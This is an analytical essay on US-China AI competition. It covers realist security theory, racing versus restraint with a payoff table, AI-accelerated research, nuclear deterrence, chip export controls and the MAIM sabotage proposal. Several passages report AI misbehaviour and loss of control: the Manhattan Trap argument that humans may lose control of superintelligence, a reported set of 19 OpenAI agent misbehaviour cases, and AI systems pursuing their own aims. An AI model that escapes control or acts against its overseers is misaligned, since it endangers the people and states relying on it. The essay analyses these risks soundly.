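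Glaser's main example of harmful arming, in Foreign Affairs, is the MIRV, a missile that carries several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Washington and Moscow both deployed MIRVs in the later Cold War to make themselves more secure. But one such missile could destroy several of the enemy's missiles on the ground, so American land-based forces became more vulnerable, which deeply worried American officials. Glaser thinks both countries would have been safer if neither had deployed MIRVs. He views more favourably the 1972 treaty that all but banned missile defences, since those defences would have threatened each side's ability to retaliate.

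Misreading motives is a large part of the problem. The Obama administration moved more forces to East Asia in response to China's growing military strength. Chinese leaders thought the American forces already there were sufficient for their stated purpose, so they saw the extra ones as hostile. The same could easily happen with compute, because nobody knows how much a country needs to be safe, and any amount may look excessive to a rival.

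Glaser's advice is harder to apply when a rival is both greedy and insecure, as he thinks America's main rivals probably are. Restraint might tempt such a state, but a stronger deterrent would frighten it. He sees no good American policy on Taiwan. Even purely defensive weapons there look threatening to Beijing, because they could encourage the island to declare independence. The security dilemma between the United States and China is at its worst over Taiwan, which is also the most important place for the supply of compute because it makes many of the advanced chips AI depends on.

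Realists disagreed about how to respond to Chinese technology long before the current AI boom. According to Glaser, offensive realists in 2003 wanted the United States to slow China's economic growth and prolong its military inferiority. Defensive realists wanted to limit missile defence, and even how far Japan and the United States combined their high technology. Today's American chip controls are much closer to the offensive realists' advice.

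### A homeland test for AI

Lonergan and Jensen's CSIS essay applies defensive realism to AI and recommends restraint as a grand strategy, which is a state's theory of how best to make itself secure. They consider the United States already very safe because of its position, its nuclear deterrent and Russia's relative decline, and they don't regard China's pursuit of AI dominance as an existential threat. They expect several centres of AI power in the coming decades, perhaps just as there are several nuclear powers.

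They propose that a gap between the United States and a rival matters only if it is large enough to undermine American security. The main consideration is whether a China with powerful AI would fundamentally threaten the integrity of the American homeland. In Grieco's formula, k stays near zero until the gap reaches that size.

Lonergan and Jensen want the United States to show restraint in its military commitments abroad, not in building AI. They think it should try to lead the world in AI, with government-supported investment, cheap energy and looser regulation at home. Europe would take on more of its own defence, and economic partnerships for chips and minerals would take over some of the functions of military alliances. They favour less punitive economic policies towards China, partly because Beijing's mineral controls showed how it can retaliate.

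By Glaser's reasoning, this is only partly a policy of restraint. Fewer American military commitments and a gentler trade policy might reassure Chinese planners, but they would also see the United States trying to build the most powerful AI in the world. Lonergan and Jensen do not discuss how Chinese planners would see that.

The homeland test is also harder to apply to AI than to armies, because a cyberattack doesn't have to cross an ocean. It is unclear whether Chinese hackers with a better model would threaten the integrity of the homeland if they could cut off electricity in several American states for a day. Officials who wanted a race could say yes to this and to much less. Still, to apply the test they would have to say what they are afraid of, which they can avoid when they talk only about winning.

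The test has a more basic limitation. Because it compares countries, it cannot identify dangers that are the same whoever builds the AI. Lonergan and Jensen do mention the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning about a catastrophic arms race, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that competition without global governance makes existential risks worse. They also present the AI researcher Yann LeCun's case for open research, and do not choose between these views.

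### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) focus on the danger that Lonergan and Jensen leave open. They grant supporters of a race to superintelligence that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then argue that if both assumptions are true, a race threatens the states taking part.

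Superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage only if it increased military power too quickly for rivals to catch up or intervene, and if it could defeat nuclear deterrence. If the United States were close to such an advantage, China would have reason to fear for its survival. It might attack American data centres or chip plants with cyber or conventional weapons and gamble that the war would stay limited.

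Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid that risk. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no reason to race against it. The United States might hide the project, which is unlikely given the size and power use of its data centres. Or China might believe it could win, which implies a race so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety. Good security against spies would stop Chinese agents from stealing the research and shrinking the American lead, but it would also make an attack by China more attractive.

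The second danger is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer constrain what the system does. Katzke and Futerman argue that this danger is worse if the racers' own assumptions are right, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. If a country lost control of a system that could defeat the world's strongest armed forces, the system would be an existential threat to that country. The very rapid progress that a decisive advantage requires would also leave the least time to develop ways of controlling the system.

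The third is concentrated power. The few people who controlled the system, whether in a company or the national security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country as well as over foreign armies, which would make a coup far easier. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

The argument about war is the most convincing of the three, because it follows almost directly from the two assumptions. But China would have to risk American nuclear retaliation before anyone knew whether the project would work, and a cautious government might wait too long. The argument about concentrated power matters a great deal to citizens but is weaker as a realist argument. The officials who decide whether to race might gain that power themselves, and the risk to liberal democracy gives China's leaders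 no reason to hold back.

Someone who expects AI to improve gradually can escape the trap by rejecting the assumption of a decisive advantage, but then loses the main reason to hurry towards superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman are content with this, since they don't object to the United States keeping a general lead in technology.

They also concede that a rational state might build something it thinks could destroy humanity. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider those two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. They might change their minds if they had reason to believe that China would hold back too.

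### When racing stops paying

Two standard games describe this choice: the prisoner's dilemma, which Keohane and his colleagues used, and the stag hunt, which Jervis takes from Rousseau. In the stag hunt, hunters eat well if they all help to trap a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag but will still go after a rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay at their posts.

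An invented example shows how the risk of disaster can turn one game into the other. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to race for advanced AI. If neither races, each gets 3. A state that races alone gets 4, and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. If at least one state races, there is also a probability p of a disaster that lowers each state's payoff by 10. In the table, A's expected payoff comes first.

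| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −10p, 4 − 10p |
| **A races** | 4 − 10p, −10p | 1 − 10p, 1 − 10p |

If B races, A always does better by 1 if it races too, because the risk exists either way. If B restrains itself, A gets 4 − 10p by racing and 3 by restraining itself. When p is 0.05, racing alone gives A 3.5, so A races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so each gets 0.5 when both could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When p is 0.2, racing alone gives A only 2, so A prefers restraint as long as B restrains itself too. This is a stag hunt, and the game changes from one to the other at p = 0.1.

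A stag hunt can still end in a race. Above the threshold, A should hold back only if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is greater than 1/(10p). The trust each side needs in the other therefore falls as the race becomes more dangerous, from 83 percent when p is 0.12 to 50 percent when p is 0.2 and 20 percent when p is 0.5.

Katzke and Futerman reach the same conclusion using illustrative payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will, which helps explain why they think verification could be far from perfect. But the threshold is this low because they assume that mutual restraint is ten times as good as a mutual race. In *Enemies in Agreement*, a book on arms control, Vaynman instead stresses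 that a state which wrongly expects restraint and fails to match a threat can lose more than it would have spent on arming.

The example's most important omission is that the two states may disagree about p. Suppose China thinks it is 0.3 and the United States thinks it is 0.05. The United States races whatever China does. China would prefer mutual restraint, but it knows the United States will race, so it races too. One optimistic government is enough to start a race, and even two worried governments may race if each believes the other is optimistic. A state that takes the danger seriously therefore has a selfish reason to share its evidence with its rival.

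That evidence is thin. In October 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own AI agents misbehaving. Together with experiments like Palisade's, such cases show that developers don't fully control their current systems, but they don't establish whether p is 0.02 or 0.4 for much stronger systems built in a hurry. The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on the size of the loss assigned to the disaster. If that loss were 100, restraint would become attractive at p = 0.01.

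The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If one racer brings a risk of 0.15 and two bring 0.3, each state does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so restraint no longer depends on trust. AGI realists would instead argue that a careful country racing alone, with time to test its systems, might lower the risk below 0.1, in which case it should race. The example also leaves out partial restraint, third countries, and companies that race against their governments' wishes.

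### If the rival changes its mind

Offensive realists doubt that restraint is safe even when both sides want it today, because intentions can change. Jervis, who is not an offensive realist, shares this worry. Rosato (2026) goes further in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. If so, where AI falls on Jervis's two variables hardly matters.

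Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, replies to Glaser. He doesn't think the balance between offence and defence is a useful concept, or that states can signal their intentions meaningfully. But for the sake of argument, he accepts Glaser's view that great powers have often behaved recklessly. The first state to follow Glaser's advice would live among reckless states, which are harder to deter than rational ones. Its allies might arrive late or behave foolishly. Mearsheimer therefore thinks the state's best protection is to be much stronger than everyone else, and that it should even consider preventive war against a rising power.

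This is a good objection to restraint by one country alone. It is less damaging to an agreement that lets each side monitor the other and resume development if the other cheats. Mearsheimer also concedes that a state which goes on the offensive to protect itself will probably make its reckless rivals more aggressive. Applied to AI, his advice on preventive war would give a leading state a reason to attack a rival's data centres before the rival caught up, and the rival would know it. This resembles the first danger in *The Manhattan Trap*.

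The harder objection for defensive realists is that a state that waits may be unable to catch up. Jervis explains that a state can wait to see what its rival does if it could survive being cheated, but has to act on the first ambiguous sign if cheating would be fatal. In the invented example, suppose a state that holds back while its rival races gets −8 instead of 0, before counting the risk of disaster. With p at 0.2, the game is still a stag hunt, but the confidence a state needs that its rival will hold back rises from 50 percent to 90 percent.

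American officials had much the same argument over whether to start a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

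## Whether being first in AI brings lasting dominance

Much of the dispute over AI, like the dispute over the hydrogen bomb, is about how much harm a rival could do with a head start. People who say that the first country to build very advanced AI will dominate the others may mean different things. The mildest claim is that the country will be ahead for a while. A stronger claim is that its lead will grow, because AI speeds up AI research and the best AI speeds it up most. The strongest is that it will gain a decisive advantage, meaning that it could disarm or defeat even a nuclear-armed rival with losses it was willing to accept. A lead could grow for years without becoming decisive, so evidence for the first two claims does not establish the third.

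### The argument for a decisive lead

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* joined these claims into a single argument in 2024. He expected AI that could do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027. Companies could then run millions of copies, which might make a decade of progress in AI methods in a year or less. This would lead to superintelligence, which would speed up weapons research in the same way. Aschenbrenner pointed to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition, twenty or thirty years ahead in technology, routed a large Iraqi army with few losses. He reasoned that a lead of a year or two in AI could become a lead of decades in weapons. He thought such a lead might threaten even nuclear forces, because better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them.

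Most of this was extrapolation when he wrote it. There is now evidence about one part of the argument, the claim that AI can speed up its own development.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. These figures don't show how much faster research goes as a whole, since the tasks that agents fail at may hold up everything else.

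METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to an answer. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

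If the doubling is real, AI must be making researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. Better methods then have to arrive three times as fast for total progress to double, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. But finding them takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, so that output grows with the square root of each, labour alone has to become 3² = 9 times as productive.

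Cotra's own range is four to nine times, but she raises her guess to about ten because researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. If the acceleration reinforces itself, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But if improvements become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them, the acceleration will fade. METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year, while Naam (2026) is sceptical in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*. The evidence so far supports a large speed-up at one leading company better than a runaway one.

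### The gap between American and Chinese models

Faster research lengthens the American lead only if Chinese developers benefit from it less. For much of 2026 they seemed to be catching up. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that Chinese models were 6 percent behind in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record.

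On 8 December, the ten best models on the index kept by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, were all American. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. That gap of 18 points was up from 4 in January. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis has since given more weight to unpublished questions and complex agent tasks, which exposed weaknesses in the Chinese models. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

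Other estimates measure the gap in months. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) gives a Mozilla estimate of four months, while *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests the gap could reach nine. These figures depend heavily on the choice of test and mostly compare released models. Still, the United States is clearly ahead, and its lead seems to have grown since October.

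Time may be the more useful unit for measuring a lead, because the same lead in time is worth more points when progress speeds up. Suppose that models improve by 12 points a year and China is nine months behind, a gap of 9 points. If the rate of progress doubles in both countries and China stays nine months behind, the gap grows to 18 points. A government looking at the scores would think its rival had fallen further behind, even though the rival would still reach today's American level in nine months.

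The lag would grow if Chinese developers couldn't keep up the pace. They have far less compute. The Huxiu article cites an estimate that a leading American developer has more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. They also can't use the unreleased models that help American researchers, unless they steal them. But a follower knows which goals are reachable and can copy published methods. China might even be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to put it to better use, Karl Mueller suggests in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

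### Why a country that is behind can still deter

James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same volume, is willing to assume that AI will become very powerful, even superintelligent, but he denies that it would undo nuclear deterrence.

His argument starts from the fact that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7 percent the size of America's, and before 1945 it would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power. Now it is quite safe from invasion because it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. America has thousands more warheads, but this doesn't make North Korea easier to invade, and North Korea has kept developing its own weapons anyway. So even if AI made the American economy several times larger, the United States still could not conquer a nuclear state.

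To escape this situation, the leader in AI would need either to carry out a disarming first strike, which destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them, or to build an almost perfect defence.

A disarming strike has to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned in an operation that nobody could test in the real world. Fearon therefore doubts that even superintelligence could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. In a hypothetical strike on 200 weapons, an attacker with an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one would have only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 percent per weapon, there would still be an 18 percent chance that at least one survived.

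Hacking the rival's command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems came back. The defender can make such an attack harder by cutting them off from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely, because the rival can design weapons to get round it. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys can overwhelm the sensors. A state could also deliver nuclear bombs without missiles, by smuggling small ones into the other country, much as traffickers smuggle drugs, or by sending them into its ports on underwater drones. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

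The rival would also have time to adapt. An AI system might design a better submarine detector in a week, but people would still have to manufacture it, install it across an ocean and learn to use it. The Modern War Institute at West Point adds that AI would help those who hide weapons as well as those who look for them. It might find a submarine by its wake, but it could also steer underwater drones that imitate submarines or insert forged images into a satellite feed.

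If a rival keeps its ability to retaliate, the leader can't dictate to it on matters the rival considers vital. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which size and strength help to decide, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about what is at stake.

The leader still has some real advantages. AI could help a country take or hold territory that its rival does not consider vital, and Fearon mentions that China might try to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Superiority in cyber operations could also make a country's conventional forces much more powerful, at least in the short run. Overall, he guesses that AI would favour the defence on land, because attackers have to expose themselves as they cross open ground.

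Fearon makes a strong case that being first in AI would not reliably give a country a decisive advantage. His argument gives less reason to expect safety, since it assumes that the country behind notices the threat and responds in time, and he accepts that a rush to restore deterrence would itself be dangerous. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. But he thinks nobody could safely trust their own government with such a power, so it would be a poor reason to race. He takes no position on AI systems that pursue their own aims, and a second-strike capability would not protect against them.

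Even without nuclear weapons, having the best model wouldn't guarantee having the best armed forces. Charles Ferguson thinks conventional power will also depend on drone production, data from real combat, and the ability to reorganise an army despite resistance from established interests. Chinese manufacturers expect to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, while an American plan from December 2025 aims for 300,000 military drones by 2027. China is weaker on combat data, because it hasn't fought a war since 1979. Iran is far behind the United States in AI, but Ferguson considers the 2026 war between them an American defeat, which he blames on obsolete weapons and a shortage of drones.

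### Whether a faster race is safer

Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND volume that a fast race to AGI might be safer than a slow one, provided that rivals can see how it is going, whereas most people who worry about a race want it to slow down. In her view, states miscalculate mainly because they are uncertain about each other's capabilities and intentions. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to crises between the United States and the Soviet Union in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The period before AGI could be similarly uncertain, so shortening it would leave less time for mistakes. Once AGI arrived, governments could use it to simulate how a rival might interpret a blockade or sanctions, and might come to share some expectations.

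Miles Brundage, who once worked on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the danger because competitors cut corners. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax safeguards if others did. By 2025, companies that once held models back for many months were giving outside testers days or weeks. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other so quickly that serious fighting begins before any leader understands why, and hotlines might be too slow to stop it.

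His timeline has been partly wrong. He expected AI to be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding by the end of 2025, but OpenAI's agents were still failing at some coding tasks in October 2026. His point about incentives doesn't depend on the date, though. In September 2026, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules. OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to move quickly, so his request suggests that some people in the race also think it is going too fast.

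Kreps's argument depends more on transparency than on speed, and a race tends to destroy transparency. She assumes that governments and rival companies can follow benchmark results and the scale of training, but admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage. In the METR assessment, for example, Anthropic gave outsiders access but then removed information that might help other developers move faster. A slower race with the same secrecy would keep states uncertain for longer, as Kreps fears, but would at least give them time to set up the monitoring she wants.

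### The American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. This period is probably the best historical test of what a decisive lead is worth. Conditions favoured the United States more than they would favour an AI leader today, because the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The American atomic monopoly brought some benefits. It helped end the war with Japan, although historians dispute how much the Soviet declaration of war also mattered. It reassured Western Europeans who lived close to a much larger Soviet army, and let President Truman send most American soldiers home. During the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948, Truman moved B-29 bombers to Britain. These bombers could not carry atomic bombs, but they may have discouraged Stalin from attacking the planes supplying the city.

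The United States could not use its monopoly on the atomic bomb to gain general control over Soviet behaviour. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with, but he left the 1945 London conference of foreign ministers without an agreement. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the Berlin blockade began that June. The Soviet Union also rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

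One reason was that the nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty two years later. These bombs could have destroyed Soviet cities but might not have stopped the Soviet army from occupying Western Europe. Another reason was that few people could believe Washington would destroy Moscow over who sat in the Polish government. Some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb, but Truman would not.

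The monopoly also ended sooner than American intelligence expected. In 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. But spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had already given Moscow the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949. According to the Modern War Institute, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive traces of the explosion on paper filters. Some senior officials in Washington still doubted the evidence, and a rival's first superintelligent system would not leave any fallout to detect.

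Supporters of a race could answer that Truman chose not to use his advantage fully, and that a bolder president might have achieved more. They could also say that AI would be easier to use than atomic bombs. A government that would never destroy a city might be willing to disable a rival's radar or quietly corrupt its weapons research. This difference may make a lead in AI more useful for coercion in small disputes, but the leader would still have to worry about what a nuclear-armed rival might do in a large one.

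### What each strategy gains or loses

Racing and withholding chips make the most sense if a decisive lead is possible, since a few extra months could settle the contest. But that possibility also gives the rival its strongest reason for a preventive attack. A hotline might prevent an accident, but it wouldn't remove the fear of losing. Unilateral restraint would be reckless. Binding limits would be more valuable to both governments, because neither can be sure of finishing first, but they would need inspectors who could catch a violation before it produced a decisive lead.

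If leads are only temporary and deterrence holds, a government that falls behind loses markets, influence and perhaps some battles, but keeps its independence. It can then tolerate a greater risk of being cheated, so agreements become easier to accept. Chip controls might still be worthwhile, but officials would have to weigh them against lost sales and Chinese retaliation, as with any other trade restriction. The best reasons for limits would be dangers that the United States and China both face, such as accidents and terrorists with biological weapons. Fearon thinks AI-assisted terrorism is a bigger worry than AI-assisted conquest, and that the two countries could have a common interest in preventing such terrorism.

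Leaders might also believe that being first in AI brings lasting dominance even if it doesn't. Mueller argues that their beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how close it really is. Two governments that both expected the winner to dominate might cut safety testing, put their nuclear forces on higher alert or attack each other's data centres. Racing harder would only confirm the rival's fears. The most useful measures here would be communication protocols and nuclear forces that can plainly survive an attack. A government that trusts its own deterrent has less to fear from a rival's better model. The Modern War Institute suggests that American officials should also tone down their talk of AI wonder weapons.

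## Denying rivals chips and threatening sabotage

A government that fears a rival's lead in AI can act without the rival's agreement, either by withholding the chips the rival needs or by threatening to sabotage its most dangerous projects. The United States has withheld chips from China since October 2022, though it has changed its mind several times. No government has openly adopted a policy of sabotaging AI projects, but American strategists have been debating one since March 2025.

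### Where the chokepoints are

Export controls focus on compute because it is the easiest AI input to withhold. Thieves can copy model weights and engineers can move abroad, but advanced AI chips are physical objects that very few factories can make. Dodge and Hochberg list the chokepoints as lithography tools (the machines that print circuits onto silicon), chip design technology, advanced packaging, talent, electricity, and the engineering know-how to run a leading chip factory. Electricity fits poorly on this list because China has the advantage there.

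A ban on finished chips limits what Chinese companies can install this year, while a ban on chipmaking equipment limits what Chinese factories can make for them later. Either ban alone would be fairly weak, because China could respond to the first by making its own chips and to the second by importing them.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading chips. The United States therefore has to persuade its allies to adopt similar controls or apply its own law to their companies. It applies its own law to foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to certain foreign goods that depend on American technology. An AI chip can fall under this rule even if it never enters the United States.

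### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 controls covered both chips and equipment. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the controls then expanded in fits and starts. In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and controlled the export of some model weights. American companies and allied governments protested. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before it was to take effect, and promised a replacement. For the next eighteen months, companies could not be sure how much of the older guidance still applied.

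The Trump administration also decided to let China buy some good chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, as the most advanced that China can buy under licence, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

In November 2026 the Commerce Department turned to renting. A Chinese company that can't import the best chips can pay a data centre in another country to run its work on them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide a significant amount of compute to companies with headquarters in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do this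 have ninety days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. (The rule refers to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order, but it covers the ordinary kind.)

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance across all data centres that work as one linked system. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. By Nvidia's specifications an H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips with similar scores to train the model on which it built R1, so the rule would cover clusters much smaller than that one.

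The bureau exempts recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users, because it doesn't consider them a security threat. But the same chips can train a language model, so somebody will have to check how they are used. Exporters also need licences to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees an unusual risk of diversion, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter reports the sale. The rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use factories in third countries.

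To get other governments to help, the bureau threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter licensing of chip purchases on countries that tolerate evasion. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce regulation. Bessent has played down his differences with the commerce secretary over chips, but foreign governments could reasonably wonder whose policy will apply next year.

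### What the controls have achieved

China is short of compute. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 percent, though its data covered only a fraction of the world's clusters. The gap between companies may be wider, since a leading American developer may have 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek. If research output grows with the square root of compute, as in Cotra's illustration, a developer with a thirty-sixth of the compute and equally good staff would get a sixth as much done. Chinese models were still only months behind American ones in late 2026, partly because a follower can copy. Export controls don't explain the whole shortage, since American companies also spend far more on data centres.

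Restricted chips still reach China despite the controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled Dell and Supermicro about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, a range too wide to settle how well enforcement works. Dodge and Hochberg also cite a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents, which found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Lawyers generally thought such renting was legal, although Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau now makes contestable claims about some earlier arrangements. Washington restricted renting more than two years after Reuters published its findings in August 2024.

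No one knows how long the chokepoints will last. Dodge and Hochberg put the "half-life" of the chokepoints at five to ten years, and think the longer figure is achievable only with proper enforcement. Five years from the first controls would be October 2027. The estimate relies on works from 2022 to 2024, and it appears in the part of their paper that an AI model largely wrote. Bessent said China's chip industry is "probably many years behind", but he was defending his own government's policy.

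Controls also give China a reason to replace American chips with its own. Bessent reports that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while China builds its own supply. Chinese chipmakers would struggle to win customers who could freely buy Nvidia's best products, and the controls have removed that competition. But China wanted technological self-sufficiency long before 2022, and announced its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, so the controls probably sped up an effort that would have happened anyway. Licensed H200 sales might slow that effort a little by keeping Chinese developers used to American hardware, but they would also give those developers more compute.

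Another objection is that controls harm negotiations. The November rule took effect on the day President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen. The two leaders still agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, but they left tariff cuts for a later meeting. So the rule did not prevent a modest agreement, though nobody can tell what Xi might have offered without it.

A supporter of controls could reply that they give Washington something to trade, but this is true only if Washington is willing to sell. If American officials intend to deny China advanced chips whatever it does, China gains nothing by making concessions. The value of the offer also falls as Chinese chips improve, which is a reason to bargain early. Karl Mueller, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, observes that rewards tend to work best when the benefits are ongoing and depend on good behaviour.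 A continuing supply of licensed chips fits this description better than a single large sale, because Washington could cut it off. But China might refuse to build its AI industry on that supply for the same reason.

### The theory of mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) combine deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their nonproliferation policy is aimed mainly at terrorists and other rogue actors, and would have governments track advanced chips about as carefully as they track enriched uranium. Competitiveness includes making chips in the United States, so that a war over Taiwan wouldn't cut off the supply. For deterrence between great powers they propose mutual assured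 AI malfunction, or MAIM. Its logic runs roughly as follows:

1. A country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others.
2. Its rivals couldn't trust it not to, whatever it promised.
3. Frontier AI depends on huge data centres that rivals can find and damage.
4. A rival that saw a bid for dominance would therefore sabotage it before it succeeded.
5. Governments that expect this will avoid making such a bid.

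If Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence is correct, it undermines the first step. But leaders might believe that step and act on it anyway, so MAIM could still describe what they would do.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens sabotage before a project is finished. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics who judge MAIM by nuclear standards. They point out that it depends on neither retaliation nor attribution (working out who carried out an attack), because sabotage can wreck a project even if no one knows who did it. They also argue that MAIM only has to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can build something they can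 verify.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states would be tempted to sabotage each other's projects with or without the theory, because spies and military hackers already prepare for it. They want governments to make the temptation less dangerous by discussing which activities would provoke sabotage, agreeing on a ladder of escalating responses, and letting each other see more of their AI development. The proposal works only if rivals can see a bid for dominance coming and stop it, and if the sabotage does not lead to war.

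### Seeing a bid for dominance coming

Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Current AI only assists researchers, so by their definition nobody has crossed this line. But companies are approaching it gradually, so it may be hard to tell when one crosses it. Even with inside access to Anthropic, METR could give only a wide range for how much AI speeds up research. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar judgment without that access.

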